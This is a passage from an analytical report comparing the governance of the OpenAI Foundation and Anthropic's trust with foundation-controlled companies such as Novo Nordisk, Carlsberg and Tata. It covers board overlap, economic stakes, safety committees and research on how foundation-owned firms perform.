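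The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the test comes after fifteen years, in 2040. The share price would have to grow about 16.6% a year to rise tenfold by then, which would make the company worth $5 trillion even if it issued no new shares. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out that OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant could bring.

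Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution, including when its committee judges a model. OpenAI's description of the warrant weakens that objection somewhat. The number of shares depends on the price at the end of the period, so the Foundation earns nothing extra by reaching the target early. But it would still lose money if a safety decision permanently lowered the company's value.

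In return for the stake and the warrant, the nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the cap. Not For Private Gain, citing 2023 reporting, puts the nonprofit's earlier equity at about 2%. The 26% stake is plainly better if the company grows large but not extraordinarily large. But if AGI produced profits far above the old caps, the nonprofit would have received all of the excess under the old arrangement, which could have been worth much more. Outsiders can't tell which arrangement is worth more without knowing the terms of the caps and the warrant.

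Because of these terms, Eldar and Ørberg read the restructuring as moving OpenAI towards control for income. Fried and Reiter use the same two categories but classify OpenAI as a socially oriented company. They argue that Hershey's trustees have a duty to raise money for a school, while the Foundation has a duty to a mission that may require the company to forgo profit.

Fried and Reiter have the stronger legal argument, but Eldar and Ørberg's reading fits the Foundation's financial incentives, and it may fit them better over time. In March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, more than twenty times its 2025 grants. As its programmes grow, more people will depend on the share price, including the Foundation's own staff. The rule on safety decisions forbids directors to consider the financial interests of stockholders, which now include those of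 the Foundation as one of the largest stockholders.

### Nine people on both boards

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had eight directors. Seven of them also joined the company's board: Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. The eighth, Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and chairs the committee. The memorandum bars the committee's chair from the company's board, but lets him attend board meetings as an observer and see the information the board regularly receives. It does not bar the committee's other members.

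In July 2026 David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run banks, joined both boards. On 9 September Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. Like Kolter, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board rather than a member.

The memorandum required a second Foundation-only director within a year, and he was appointed seven weeks before the deadline. OpenAI had earlier written that an existing Foundation director would "transition" off the company's board, but all seven directors who sat on both boards stayed on both. The number of people on the Foundation's board alone rose from one to two, while the number on both boards rose from seven to nine. The overlap fell only from 88% to 82% of the Foundation's board.

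In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He advised outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify.

The overlap matters most for the power to remove directors. If the company's board neglected the mission, the Foundation's board would have to replace it, and nine of the eleven people voting, all except Kolter and Christiano, would be deciding about themselves and their colleagues. Not For Private Gain argues that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the power to hire and fire is "effectively meaningless". Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, thinks the final settlement is much stronger than the 2024 proposal,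 but she told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Some directors have other business ties to OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, reports that Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner, and that Altman and D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Vélez's and Vince's companies are OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides whether a relationship compromises a director's independence.

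OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and advances the mission and commercial success together. This argument has some merit, because a separate board would know less about the models and might intervene too late or for poor reasons. Anthropic's trustees have to manage that weakness from outside the boardroom. But the argument supports giving the Foundation's directors information, which they can get without a vote at the company, as Kolter does as an observer.

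OpenAI (2025) also disputed its critics' legal case, writing to California's attorney general in May 2025, before the terms were final, that many of their arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". After the deal, OpenAI did not answer a request for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The memorandum's safeguard is annual training for the shared directors on their two sets of duties. This may help a director who is unsure which duty applies, but it does nothing about a conflict of interest.

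Critics disagree about how much control the nonprofit lost in 2025. Not For Private Gain calls the change a significant downgrade, because the nonprofit used to control the management of the business. Fried and Reiter find the old and new structures very similar, because investors could not replace the people in charge under either. They also worry that directors who answer to nobody could sacrifice too much profit and damage the mission as well.

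### The Foundation and Anthropic's trust compared

| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the board | Appoints every director | Elects four of seven; the nominating committee and employees can contest one |
| Its own members on the company's board | Nine of eleven | None |
| Economic stake | 26% in October 2025, plus a warrant | None |
| What other holders can do | Remove up to a third of directors a year by a two-thirds vote; the Foundation replaces them | Override the trust by a supermajority, on terms that are not public |
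| Safety powers | A committee can halt a release; directors consider only the mission | None of its own; its directors balance safety against other interests |
| Veto over a sale or a change of mission | Yes | Only through its directors |

The override is the sharpest legal difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Fried and Reiter describe OpenAI's controllers as "fully insulated", because investors cannot end the Foundation's control without its consent, and Anthropic's as only "partly insulated". The OpenAI memorandum gives special rights only to the Foundation, with no equivalent to the Anthropic founders' 50.1% of the general vote.

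If OpenAI's management wanted to release a profitable model that others considered too dangerous, as in the dispute described earlier for Anthropic, the safety committee could halt the release by itself, even if every director of the company supported it. At Anthropic, the trust's four directors would have to stay united and bring the matter to a board vote in time.

Altman's best recourse would then be the Foundation's board, which created the committee and can presumably change its members. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. They would still owe a duty to the mission when they voted, and an attorney general could sue them for neglecting it. But the memorandum requires them only to give California's attorney general advance notice before narrowing the committee's authority.

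## How do the foundations behind Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg use their control?

These foundations usually do little more than fill a couple of seats on the company's board and meet its leaders a few times a year. In the autumn of 2025, however, the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced seven of the eight directors Novo Nordisk's shareholders had elected. It took 24 days, and the other shareholders could not have stopped it. The Carlsberg Foundation has a majority of almost the same size, but its chair says she would never do what Novo's chair did.

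### Charter, board and regulator

Denmark had 1,435 enterprise foundations in 2023, according to *passe eller succes?*, a book by Læssø and Hyllegaard that the Carlsberg Foundation published for its 150th anniversary. The companies these foundations controlled produced 24% of the country's value added in 2022 and 26% of its exports. The publisher admits that it is not a neutral observer, and the book includes some critics, who ask whether too much power lies with a few boards that choose their own members. Rasmus Feldthusen, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, says in the book that a foundation can hold a long-term course, but that no controlling owner can step in if its board goes wrong.

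A charter and a regulator partly make up for that missing owner. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter, its *Articles of Association*, gives it four purposes. The first is to provide a stable basis for the business and research of Novo Nordisk and its sister company Novonesis, which makes biological products for industry. The others are medical research, diabetes hospitals in Denmark, and wider scientific, humanitarian and social causes. The Foundation's board must vote unanimously to change any of these purposes and by a two-thirds majority to make other amendments. The regulator must also approve changes.

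The Novo Nordisk Foundation has ten board members. Seven serve one-year terms and choose new members of their group by a two-thirds majority, or five votes if all seven take part. Employees elect the other three, who have no say in choosing the seven. But changing the foundation's purpose requires a unanimous vote, so a single employee representative can block it.

The Danish Business Authority, which Thomsen calls the Foundation Authority, regulates the foundations. It can require a foundation's board to meet, and extraordinary business decisions that might endanger the foundation's purpose need its approval. Thomsen notes that it occasionally intervenes over donation policy or board members' pay. But foundations are largely free to decide who runs their companies.

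### From the Foundation to Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all of Novo Holdings, an investment company that holds the controlling shares in Novo Nordisk and Novonesis. At the end of 2024, Novo Holdings had 28.1% of Novo Nordisk's capital and 77.1% of the votes, according to the Foundation's *Ownership* page. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the Foundation's chair, showed the same percentages at a conference in March 2026 (Sørensen 2026, in *Hvordan sikrer erhvervsdrivende fonde vækst, innovation og kapital*).

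Most of this voting power comes from the ten-vote A shares, all of which Novo Holdings owns. Based on the amounts on Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* page, the A shares make up 24% of the capital and carry 76% of the votes. The Foundation could therefore sell all its B shares and still win any simple majority vote.

The Foundation's charter forbids it from ever parting with Novo Holdings and requires it to stop Novo Holdings from selling A shares in either company. The Foundation has more freedom with B shares, although its own policy is to keep at least 25.5% of each company's capital.

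The Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter puts the company's health above the Foundation's control of it, but only as a last resort. The Foundation may give up control only if Novo Nordisk has to raise capital or merge to stay internationally competitive, two-thirds of the Foundation's board agree, and the regulator consents. The Foundation must then try to keep a material influence.

Another clause requires the Foundation to vote against any proposal to narrow the company's stated purpose unless two-thirds of the Foundation's board and the Danish authorities have approved.

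The Foundation also has a lot of money at stake. Novo Nordisk (2026) reported a dividend of DKK 11.70 a share for 2025. On 28.1% of the shares, that comes to about DKK 14.7 billion. For comparison, the Foundation awarded around DKK 10 billion in grants in 2024.

### How the Foundation replaced the board

In May 2025, Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. The share price had fallen by more than 53%, according to Redacción Médica's *Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen deja la presidencia de Novo Nordisk* (2025). The American drug company Eli Lilly was taking market share from Wegovy, Novo Nordisk's weight-loss drug. Mike Doustdar became chief executive in August, and in September the company announced a reorganisation and large-scale layoffs.

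The change of chief executive also brought Sørensen back into the company, which he had run from 2000 to 2016. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined the board as an observer and was due to become a full director the following year. The Foundation said that he had valuable experience to share.

The Foundation and the company's board then disagreed about who should sit on the board. Helge Lund, the company's chair, described the dispute when Novo Nordisk (2025) called an extraordinary shareholder meeting on 21 October. The board had proposed adding some new skills while keeping continuity, but the Foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". Since the Foundation controlled most of the votes, the board decided to let shareholders elect new directors. Lund, the vice chair Henrik Poulsen and five independent directors did not stand for re-election, which left Kasim Kutay, the chief executive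 of Novo Holdings, and four employee-elected directors.

Sørensen argued that the old board had been "too slow in recognizing" changes in the market for obesity drugs, BioPharma Dive reported. He may have been right about the delay, but the Foundation had also been well placed to notice it. Kutay sat on the board, and the Foundation's policy was for its chair and vice chair to meet the company's chair several times a year.

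The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) nominated Sørensen as Novo Nordisk's new chair for two to three years. He was to support Doustdar's plans and find a successor who could lead the board into the 2030s. Sørensen remained chair of the Foundation, but Lars Green, another member of the Foundation's board, replaced him as chair of Novo Holdings.

This went against the Foundation's published ownership policy. A year earlier, the Foundation had written that it supported company chairs independent of it, and that independent boards ensured an "arm's length relationship". But the charter doesn't require this independence, so the Foundation's board could depart from the policy without asking the regulator.

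At the meeting on 14 November, shareholders elected Sørensen as chair, Cees de Jong as vice chair, and Britt Meelby Jensen and Stephan Engels as directors (Novo Nordisk, 2025). The Foundation had also nominated Mikael Dolsten, but he was no longer a candidate, and Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the Foundation would not replace him before the meeting. With Kutay, the board now had five directors elected by shareholders, two of whom also held senior posts at the Foundation or its holding company.

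### What the other shareholders could do

Four days before the meeting, Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Novo Nordisk's third-largest shareholder with 1.79% of the company, announced that it would abstain. It gave no reason (Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025)). The California State Teachers' Retirement System planned to vote against the changes, according to Bloomberg's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025). Reuters reported that Sørensen's two roles worried some investors, despite calls for stronger leadership.

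These votes could only register a protest, because the Foundation would have won by 77% to 23% even if every other shareholder had opposed Sørensen. The Norwegian fund's B shares carried about 0.6% of the total vote.

The Foundation can choose Novo Nordisk's directors alone, but it needs support from other shareholders to change the company's articles. According to the *Corporate governance* statement in Novo Nordisk's 2025 annual report, a change requires two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting. If every share were represented, the Foundation would need the holders of about 54% of the remaining capital to join it.

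The slump had also reduced the value of the Foundation's own stake. The Norwegian fund's stake was worth $5.54 billion at the end of June 2025, which implies that the Foundation's was worth about $87 billion. By November the shares had fallen 51% since the start of the year. The other investors therefore had little reason to suspect the Foundation of neglecting profit. But they lacked a chair who could represent them if their interests and the Foundation's ever diverged.

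The Norwegian fund abstained again on Sørensen's re-election in March 2026, this time citing concerns about shareholder protection (Chopping (2026), in *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*). Shareholders re-elected him anyway at the annual meeting and added three directors, Helena Saxon, Jan van de Winkel and Ramona Sequeira. Sørensen also chairs the board's People & Governance Committee. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate Governance Report 2025* acknowledges that only half the members of two other committees, including the one on pay, count as independent, while the Danish governance recommendations call for a majority. The company says it needs the other seats for employees and the controlling shareholder.

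Kasper Meisner Nielsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, thinks the affair could make foreign investors think less of all Danish foundations that own listed companies (Kongskov, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*, June 2026).

The consequences seem to have been mild for the people who lost their posts. In October 2026, the drug company Lundbeck named Jørgensen as its next chair (Jæger (2026), in *Tidligere Novo-direktør lander ny post*). A foundation controls Lundbeck too, and Green was on its board when he took over at Novo Holdings. Poulsen, the former vice chair, chairs Carlsberg. Directors may find it easier to give way to a foundation when they can still get posts at other companies. But these appointments also support the critics' complaint that a small circle runs much of Danish business.

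### Carlsberg's more distant foundation

The brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, at first to run the Carlsberg Laboratory. It became the owner of his brewery after he died in 1887, according to the Carlsberg Foundation's *Ownership of Carlsberg A/S* (2024). It still mainly funds science. In 2025 it awarded DKK 1,026 million, including DKK 757 million for basic research, according to the Carlsberg Foundation's *Annual reports and key figures* (2025). Carlsberg paid it DKK 700 million in dividends, and its other investments returned DKK 501 million.

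The Carlsberg Foundation held 29.63% of Carlsberg's capital and 77.25% of the votes at the end of 2024, according to its *Asset management & investments* (2025). Its charter requires it to keep a majority of the votes, but the Foundation has relaxed the rules on how much capital it must hold so that Carlsberg could issue shares for acquisitions.

The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects all five members of the Carlsberg Foundation's board from among its own Danish members, whereas Novo's foundation chooses its own board. Under the Carlsberg Foundation's rules, board members serve for five years, one place comes up each year, and nobody may stay past the age of 70 or for more than 15 years in total (Carlsbergfondet, 2025). Scholars therefore control one of the world's big brewers. The Academy has some reason to choose them carefully, because much of the brewery's dividend pays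 for research. Neither AI lab has an outside electorate of this kind.

The Carlsberg Foundation once controlled the company much more closely. After the brewery's merger and listing in 1970, all five members of the Foundation's board automatically joined the company's board, though no law or charter required this. The Foundation decided in November 2020 to end the custom and announced the change the following February (Carlsberg Foundation, 2021). Since the spring of 2023 it has had two seats, one for its chair, who is meant to serve as the company's deputy chair, and one for a member whom the Foundation's board selects after an annual review of skills. They sit with six independent directors and five employee representatives.

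With only two of thirteen seats, the Foundation relies mainly on discussion. It keeps in regular contact with the company's management but leaves the company to run the business. It says it aims to be able to vote for the proposals put to shareholder meetings, which means settling any disagreement beforehand. Majken Schultz, who chairs the Foundation, told Kongskov that the Foundation's board must understand the market and have advisers ready for a crisis. She added that if the Foundation has "red lines", the company needs to know them.

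Schultz said the Novo affair had confirmed that the Carlsberg Foundation should do the opposite and keep its distance. She has a personal connection to the dispute, as deputy chair of Carlsberg's board under Poulsen. The drawback of her approach is that a distant foundation depends on independent directors to notice trouble in time, and Sørensen's complaint was that Novo Nordisk's independent directors had not.

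The Carlsberg charter contains one instruction to put something ahead of profit. The Foundation must uphold, as far as possible, Jacobsen's "Golden Words", under which the breweries are, "regardless of immediate profit, to develop the art of making beer". This is the closest either foundation comes to the mission of an AI lab, but it is much less demanding, because good beer tends to sell and the word "immediate" still allows the breweries to seek profit later.

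### How far the comparison with an AI lab goes

Thomsen calls the separation between a foundation and its company "managerial distance", a term he introduced with Henry Hansmann. The distance is greatest when the two boards share no members. Carlsberg's foundation has increased it since 2020, while Novo's reduced it in 2025. OpenAI's foundation and company share nine directors, so the distance there is very small, much as it was at Carlsberg for half a century. Anthropic is at the other extreme because its trust shares no members with the company's board.

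The Novo Nordisk Foundation had a list of candidates ready on the day the old directors announced they were leaving. This shows how fast a controlling body can act when nobody else can refuse its candidates. Anthropic's trust can choose freely for only three of its four seats, since someone else can refuse its candidate for the fourth, and it has sometimes left seats empty.

But the Foundation was working with the chief executive, Doustdar. It endorsed his appointment and his plans, and presented the new board as a way to help him carry them out. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, faced opposition from staff and investors when they dismissed Altman in 2023. Novo Nordisk's experience is therefore weak evidence that a controlling body could prevail over popular managers who wanted to release a dangerous model.

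The affair also shows that a published policy does little to bind a controlling body that can change it. The Foundation still holds all the A shares, which the charter bans it from selling. But it dropped its commitment to an independent chair, which was only a policy, within about a year of publishing it. OpenAI likewise never carried out its plan to take a shared director off the company's board. An AI lab that wants its controlling body to stay independent would do better to write that into a charter that can't be amended without a public authority's involvement.

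The financial stake is a larger difference. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had tens of billions of dollars at risk and a charter whose first purpose was to give the company a stable basis, so it had strong reasons to intervene when sales disappointed. Fried and Reiter argue that the interests of Novo Nordisk's controller and its investors are too closely aligned for a severe conflict to be possible. The events of 2025 suggest that their claim is slightly too strong, because investors can agree with a controller about profit and still object to how it uses its power. At an AI lab, investors and the controller could disagree about both.

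The Danish charters give no guidance on when a company should give up profit for the public's safety, and neither foundation has an explicit duty to make its company do so. Drug regulators decide whether Novo Nordisk's medicines are safe enough to sell. Novo's foundation replaced the company's board because it thought the company was reacting too slowly to a competitor, whereas Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation may one day have to replace directors for responding to a competitor too quickly.

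## Do foundation-controlled companies perform as well as others?

Foundation-controlled companies perform as well as others on average, and the large ones may do slightly better. Most of the evidence comes from Denmark, which has enough foundation-controlled companies for researchers to compare them with other companies and with each other.

### Why theory predicts poor results

Economists usually assume that a company runs well when somebody who profits from it watches the managers. Shareholders can vote out a weak board, and if they don't, a bidder can buy the company cheaply and replace the board. A controlling foundation removes both threats, and its own board members cannot keep the profits. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, found that members of Danish foundation boards earned about $13,600 a year, a third of what directors of other listed companies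 received. Their pay did not depend on the company's results. Their average age was 64, so probably few of them were trying to impress a future employer.

Foundations also tend to keep most of their wealth in one business and resist issuing shares that would dilute their control. Thomsen writes in his review of the research that foundation ownership should in theory be "a recipe for disaster".

Other economists think a weak profit motive can be an advantage. Owners who want profit may be tempted to sell poor products to customers who can't judge quality, or to break promises to employees when that is profitable. A foundation gains less from doing so, so customers and employees may trust its company more. On this view, foundation control should work best for products such as medicines, whose quality is hard to judge.

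### What the comparisons show

*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) made one of the early comparisons, using the 300 largest Danish companies. Hansmann and Thomsen set its results beside those for two later periods. The table shows average return on equity, defined here as profit before interest and tax as a percentage of shareholders' capital.

| Period | Danish companies compared | Foundation-owned | Others |
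|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1992 | From the 300 largest | 11.4% | Family-owned 11.3%; dispersed shareholders 10.9% |
| 1995–2002 | From the 1,000 largest | 14.5% | Family-owned 12.4%; dispersed shareholders 9.1% |
| 2003–2008 | 109 foundation-owned companies and listed companies | 11.1% | Listed companies 12.7% |

None of these gaps is statistically significant. Returns varied less among the foundation-owned companies, with a standard deviation of 18.7 percentage points in the last period, compared with 27.0 for the listed companies. Hansmann and Thomsen report that Markus Herrmann and Günter Franke found similar profitability in Germany, as did James Dzansi in Sweden.

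The averages combine different results for large and small companies. Thomsen describes a study by Christa Børsting and colleagues of all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012. The large ones earned more on their assets than other large companies, while the small ones earned less than other small companies. Sales at foundation-owned companies also grew more slowly, by 4.8% a year compared with 6.7% at other companies.

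In the working paper *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) extend the comparison to listed companies in more than 40 countries from 2001 to 2020. They counted a company as foundation-owned if a foundation was its largest owner and held at least 20% of the votes. They matched these companies with others of similar size in the same industry, giving a sample of 296 companies, 97 of them foundation-owned.

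After adjusting for other differences, Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies' return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the comparison companies. Their Tobin's q (the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, divided by its total assets) was about 0.5 higher, a large gap given that the comparison companies averaged 1.32. The advantage was greater in the life sciences, as the argument about trust predicts.

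However, the gaps shrink in tests that give less weight to extreme cases. For companies in the middle half of the range, the difference was about 0.07 to 0.14 in Tobin's q and about 1.5 points in return on assets. Most of the average gap in Tobin's q therefore probably comes from a small group of very highly valued companies.

Acquisitions offer another test, because managers whom nobody watches may overpay for other companies to run a bigger company themselves. Schröder and Thomsen looked at share prices in the seven days around each announcement. Shares in foundation-owned buyers beat the market by 1.2% on average and shares in other buyers by 0.9%, so investors evidently did not expect the foundation-owned companies to waste money.

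Foundation-owned companies also seem more stable. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that they replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. The evidence on employees is mixed. Børsting and Thomsen found that Danish foundation-owned companies had better public reputations, kept staff longer and paid higher wages. In the international sample, Schröder and Thomsen found lower labour costs per employee, and only weak evidence that foundation-owned companies cut fewer jobs during the 2008 financial crisis.

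### Managerial distance

Some foundation-owned companies are much more profitable than others, although none of their foundations has an owner. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) attributed part of the difference to managerial distance, meaning how separate a foundation's board, staff and offices are from its company's. Carlsberg's foundation has increased this distance since 2020, while Novo's has reduced it.

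Their later paper, published in its final form in 2021, measures this with a score called the Foundation Governance Index. A foundation gets one point for each of these:

- no more than two members of its board sit on the company's board
- outside investors own some of the company's shares, which do not trade publicly
- outside investors own shares that trade on a stock exchange
- the foundation owns more than one company
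- the foundation and the company have different addresses
- the foundation's charter gives it a general charitable purpose

A company cannot earn both of the points for outside investors, so the maximum is five.

Hansmann and Thomsen applied the index to 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008, comparing them only with one another. Companies with no points earned 3.3% on their assets, and those with five earned 12.6%. After adjusting for size, age, industry and year, each additional point was associated with a return 1.1 percentage points higher. This is a substantial difference, since the average company earned 5%.

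Profitability did not rise steadily as the boards separated. It was highest where the boards shared a few members:

| Share of the foundation's board also on the company's board | Share of the sample | Return on assets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3.5% |
| Up to 25% | 16% | 9.4% |
| 25% to 50% | 17% | 4.5% |
| 50% to 75% | 18% | 3.9% |
| More than 75%, but not all | 3% | 4.5% |
| All | 39% | 4.0% |

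Foundation boards had six members on average, so an overlap of up to 25% usually meant one or two people. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that such an overlap keeps the foundation informed while leaving most of its board free to judge the company.

They think distance makes it harder for managers to win over the foundation's board, and easier for the board to have them replaced. With each extra point on the index, the odds that a company changed its chief executive in a given year were 1.6 times higher, and the link was stronger at companies with weak profits. Even so, only about 6.5% of the companies in the sample changed chief executive in a given year, against 17% of American companies.

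Distance may also change how board members see their role. Someone who isn't helping to run the company can act as a "virtual owner", standing in for a founder who wanted the business to outlive him. Hansmann and Thomsen find this idea promising because it could explain why foundation-owned companies do well in general. But they cannot use their data to separate it from the simpler explanation that independent boards supervise managers better.

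The data also leave some doubt about whether distance causes higher profits. Profits might instead cause distance, since a profitable company can more easily list its shares or pay for a separate foundation office. But Hansmann and Thomsen found that a foundation's distance score in 1998 predicted its company's later profits, while high profits in 1998 did not predict a high score later. The link disappeared when they compared each company only with itself over time, though that test had little chance of finding an effect because scores barely changed within five years. Some lasting quality of the better companies could still explain both their profits and their scores.

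In Denmark, a small overlap was associated with the highest profits, but OpenAI's overlap is 82% and Anthropic's is zero. The Danish sample contains the equivalent of only about three companies with an overlap like OpenAI's and eight with none, too few to predict how either lab will perform. The idea of virtual ownership also fits Anthropic poorly. A Danish board member can be loyal to a founder who died long ago, but Anthropic's founders still run the company, so a trustee who identified with them would find it harder to oppose them.

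### Which companies the studies miss

Foreign companies often buy profitable Danish companies, which then leave the stock exchange and drop out of comparisons with listed companies. Foundations generally refuse to sell, so the comparisons lose more of the strongest investor-owned companies than of the strongest foundation-owned ones. Hansmann and Thomsen also chose their 110 companies by size in 2006, so their sample leaves out foundation-owned businesses that had already failed or shrunk below the size threshold.

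Founders may also have chosen to give already strong companies to foundations. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, whereas unusually high profits typically fade within about five. They also found that companies owned by a foundation for more than 45 years performed better than those owned for less time. But this may reflect survival, because foundations whose companies did badly are less likely to still control a listed company after 45 years. An earlier Danish study by Thomsen found that the relative performance of foundation-owned companies got worse as the companies aged.

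Companies that change to foundation ownership allow a more direct test. Thomsen reports that he and Johan Kuhn compared such companies with similar ones that did not change, and found no significant effect on performance. This suggests that foundation control neither damages a company nor explains much of its success, although a small effect could have gone undetected.

When companies are weighted by size, the Danish figures also mostly reflect a handful of businesses. Foundation-owned companies made up about 70% of the value of the Danish stock market, and the three largest Danish companies were Novo Nordisk, the shipping group Maersk and Carlsberg. The data end well before Novo Nordisk's slump and the replacement of its board in 2025.

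The best-known European examples are in fairly stable industries and have the steady income from brands and patents that Eldar and Ørberg describe. The studies adjust for industry, so they can compare a foundation-owned brewer with other brewers, but they cannot show how foundation control would work in a new industry where products change every few months and companies need enormous amounts of capital.

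Thomsen has written or co-written most of this research, and his 2025 paper with Schröder acknowledges funding from several Danish enterprise foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Carlsberg Foundation. This makes replication by others more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Schröder and Thomsen don't claim that foundation ownership causes better performance in general. Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick reached a much less favourable conclusion about Hershey, but they studied a single event at that one company.

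### Returns, restraint and the Danish banks

Eldar and Ørberg object that good financial results do not explain why a nonprofit with a social mission would want to control a business. Good results at an AI lab would be even harder to interpret. High profits could mean that the controlling body had combined safety with commercial success, or that it had stopped resisting investors. Low turnover among managers is equally ambiguous, since a foundation that rarely replaces them may be patient or passive.

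Some of the research covers more than profit. Schröder and Thomsen cite their own finding that foundation-owned companies perform better on environmental and social measures, and they add that these companies are more likely to state a purpose beyond profit. But publishing such a statement is easy. And if the same companies do better on both profit and social measures, the companies may seldom have had to choose between the two. None of these studies tests whether a foundation made its company delay or withdraw a profitable product because it was dangerous.

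The closest example is Danish banking before 2008, although both main studies leave banks out of their statistics. Hansmann and Thomsen describe a 1988 law that allowed savings associations to become listed banks controlled by foundations. Only six of the 17 that converted survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis because they had taken excessive risks, and critics partly blamed poor supervision by the foundations' directors.

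The law had originally required more than half of each foundation's board to also sit on the bank's board, an overlap of the kind OpenAI has now. The Danish parliament removed that requirement in 2011. The bank failures show that a controlling body whose members gain nothing personally from profit can still let a company take dangerous risks. They don't prove that foundation control or overlapping boards made failure more likely, because Hansmann and Thomsen do not give a failure rate for comparable investor-owned banks.

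## What does Tata show about trusts that control through a holding company?

The Tata Trusts own about two-thirds of Tata Sons, yet the company's board overruled the trusts' chairman twice in the autumn of 2026. The trusts' two nominees voted on opposite sides. Because the trusts control dozens of businesses through this one board, a quarrel among a few trustees can affect all those businesses.

### From the trusts to the listed companies

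"Tata Trusts" is a collective name for several charities. The Sir Dorabji Tata Trust owns 27.98% of Tata Sons and the Sir Ratan Tata Trust owns 23.56% (Dharma, 2026, *Tata Tussle Explained*). Smaller trusts bring the total to about 66%. The largest minority shareholder is the Shapoorji Pallonji Group (SP Group), the Mistry family's construction business, with 18.37%. Tata companies own another 12.87% (National Herald, *Tata Sons board backs listing, rejects Noel Tata's restructuring plan*). Tata Sons is unlisted, but the group below it includes 26 listed companies.

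The trusts own about 66% of Tata Sons, which owns roughly 72% of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an IT services company. The trusts' indirect economic share in TCS is therefore about 48%, although Tata Sons can win any simple majority vote there. In a company where Tata Sons held a third of the shares, the trusts' share would be 22%. The true figures are slightly higher because the trusts also partly own the Tata companies that hold shares in Tata Sons.

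### What the trusts' nominees can block

The Tata Trusts have two-thirds of the votes in Tata Sons, which would normally let them elect the whole board. Under the company's articles of association, they instead nominate a third of the directors and hold a veto. The Supreme Court of India's *Tata Consultancy Services Limited versus Cyrus Investments Pvt. Ltd. and Ors* (2021) quotes the articles at length.

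Article 104B lets the Dorabji and Ratan Tata trusts jointly nominate a third of the directors, and remove those nominees, as long as the Tata Trusts hold at least 40% of the ordinary shares. If the two trusts disagree, a majority of all their trustees decides.

Under Article 121, any board decision that requires a majority of the directors also requires the votes of a majority of the trusts' nominees at the meeting. The nominees cannot pass anything by themselves, but they can stop almost anything. Article 121A lists matters that must come to the board, including:

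- the five-year strategy and the annual business plan
- borrowing that takes debt above twice the company's net worth
- investments above Rs 1 billion that are not in the annual plan
- any issue of Tata Sons shares
- any change to the trusts' rights
- how Tata Sons votes its shares in the companies below it

The last item extends the veto to shareholder meetings at fifteen named companies, among them TCS, Tata Steel and Tata Motors.

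Article 86 protects the trusts at Tata Sons' own shareholder meetings. A meeting has no quorum unless a representative jointly nominated by the two main trusts attends.

### The removal of Cyrus Mistry

In December 2012 Cyrus Mistry, whose family owns the SP Group, succeeded Ratan Tata as chairman of Tata Sons. A committee of the trusts' nominees had picked him. On 24 October 2016 the board dismissed him and brought Ratan Tata back as interim chairman. Tata Sons said that Mistry had lost the confidence of seven of the nine directors.

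He lost his posts at other Tata companies within two months. Shareholders of TCS and two others removed him as a director in December, and he resigned from at least five more boards before shareholders could remove him. In February 2017 Tata Sons' shareholders removed him from its board.

Two Mistry companies petitioned the National Company Law Tribunal, claiming oppression and mismanagement. Indian law allows the tribunal to intervene when a majority runs a company in a way that harms other shareholders or the company itself. The companies complained that the trustees had used their special rights to turn directors into puppets, and blamed Ratan Tata for expensive failures such as the purchase of the steelmaker Corus. They also said that at a board meeting in June 2016, the trusts' nominees left the room to take instructions from Ratan Tata, who was not a director, about an acquisition by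 Tata Power.

The tribunal rejected every claim in 2018. It held that a board may dismiss its chairman, and that the trusts had given up power by accepting a third of the board seats when they could have filled most of them. It blamed Mistry for the June episode, because Tata Power had signed the deal 17 days before the meeting without first bringing it to Tata Sons' board.

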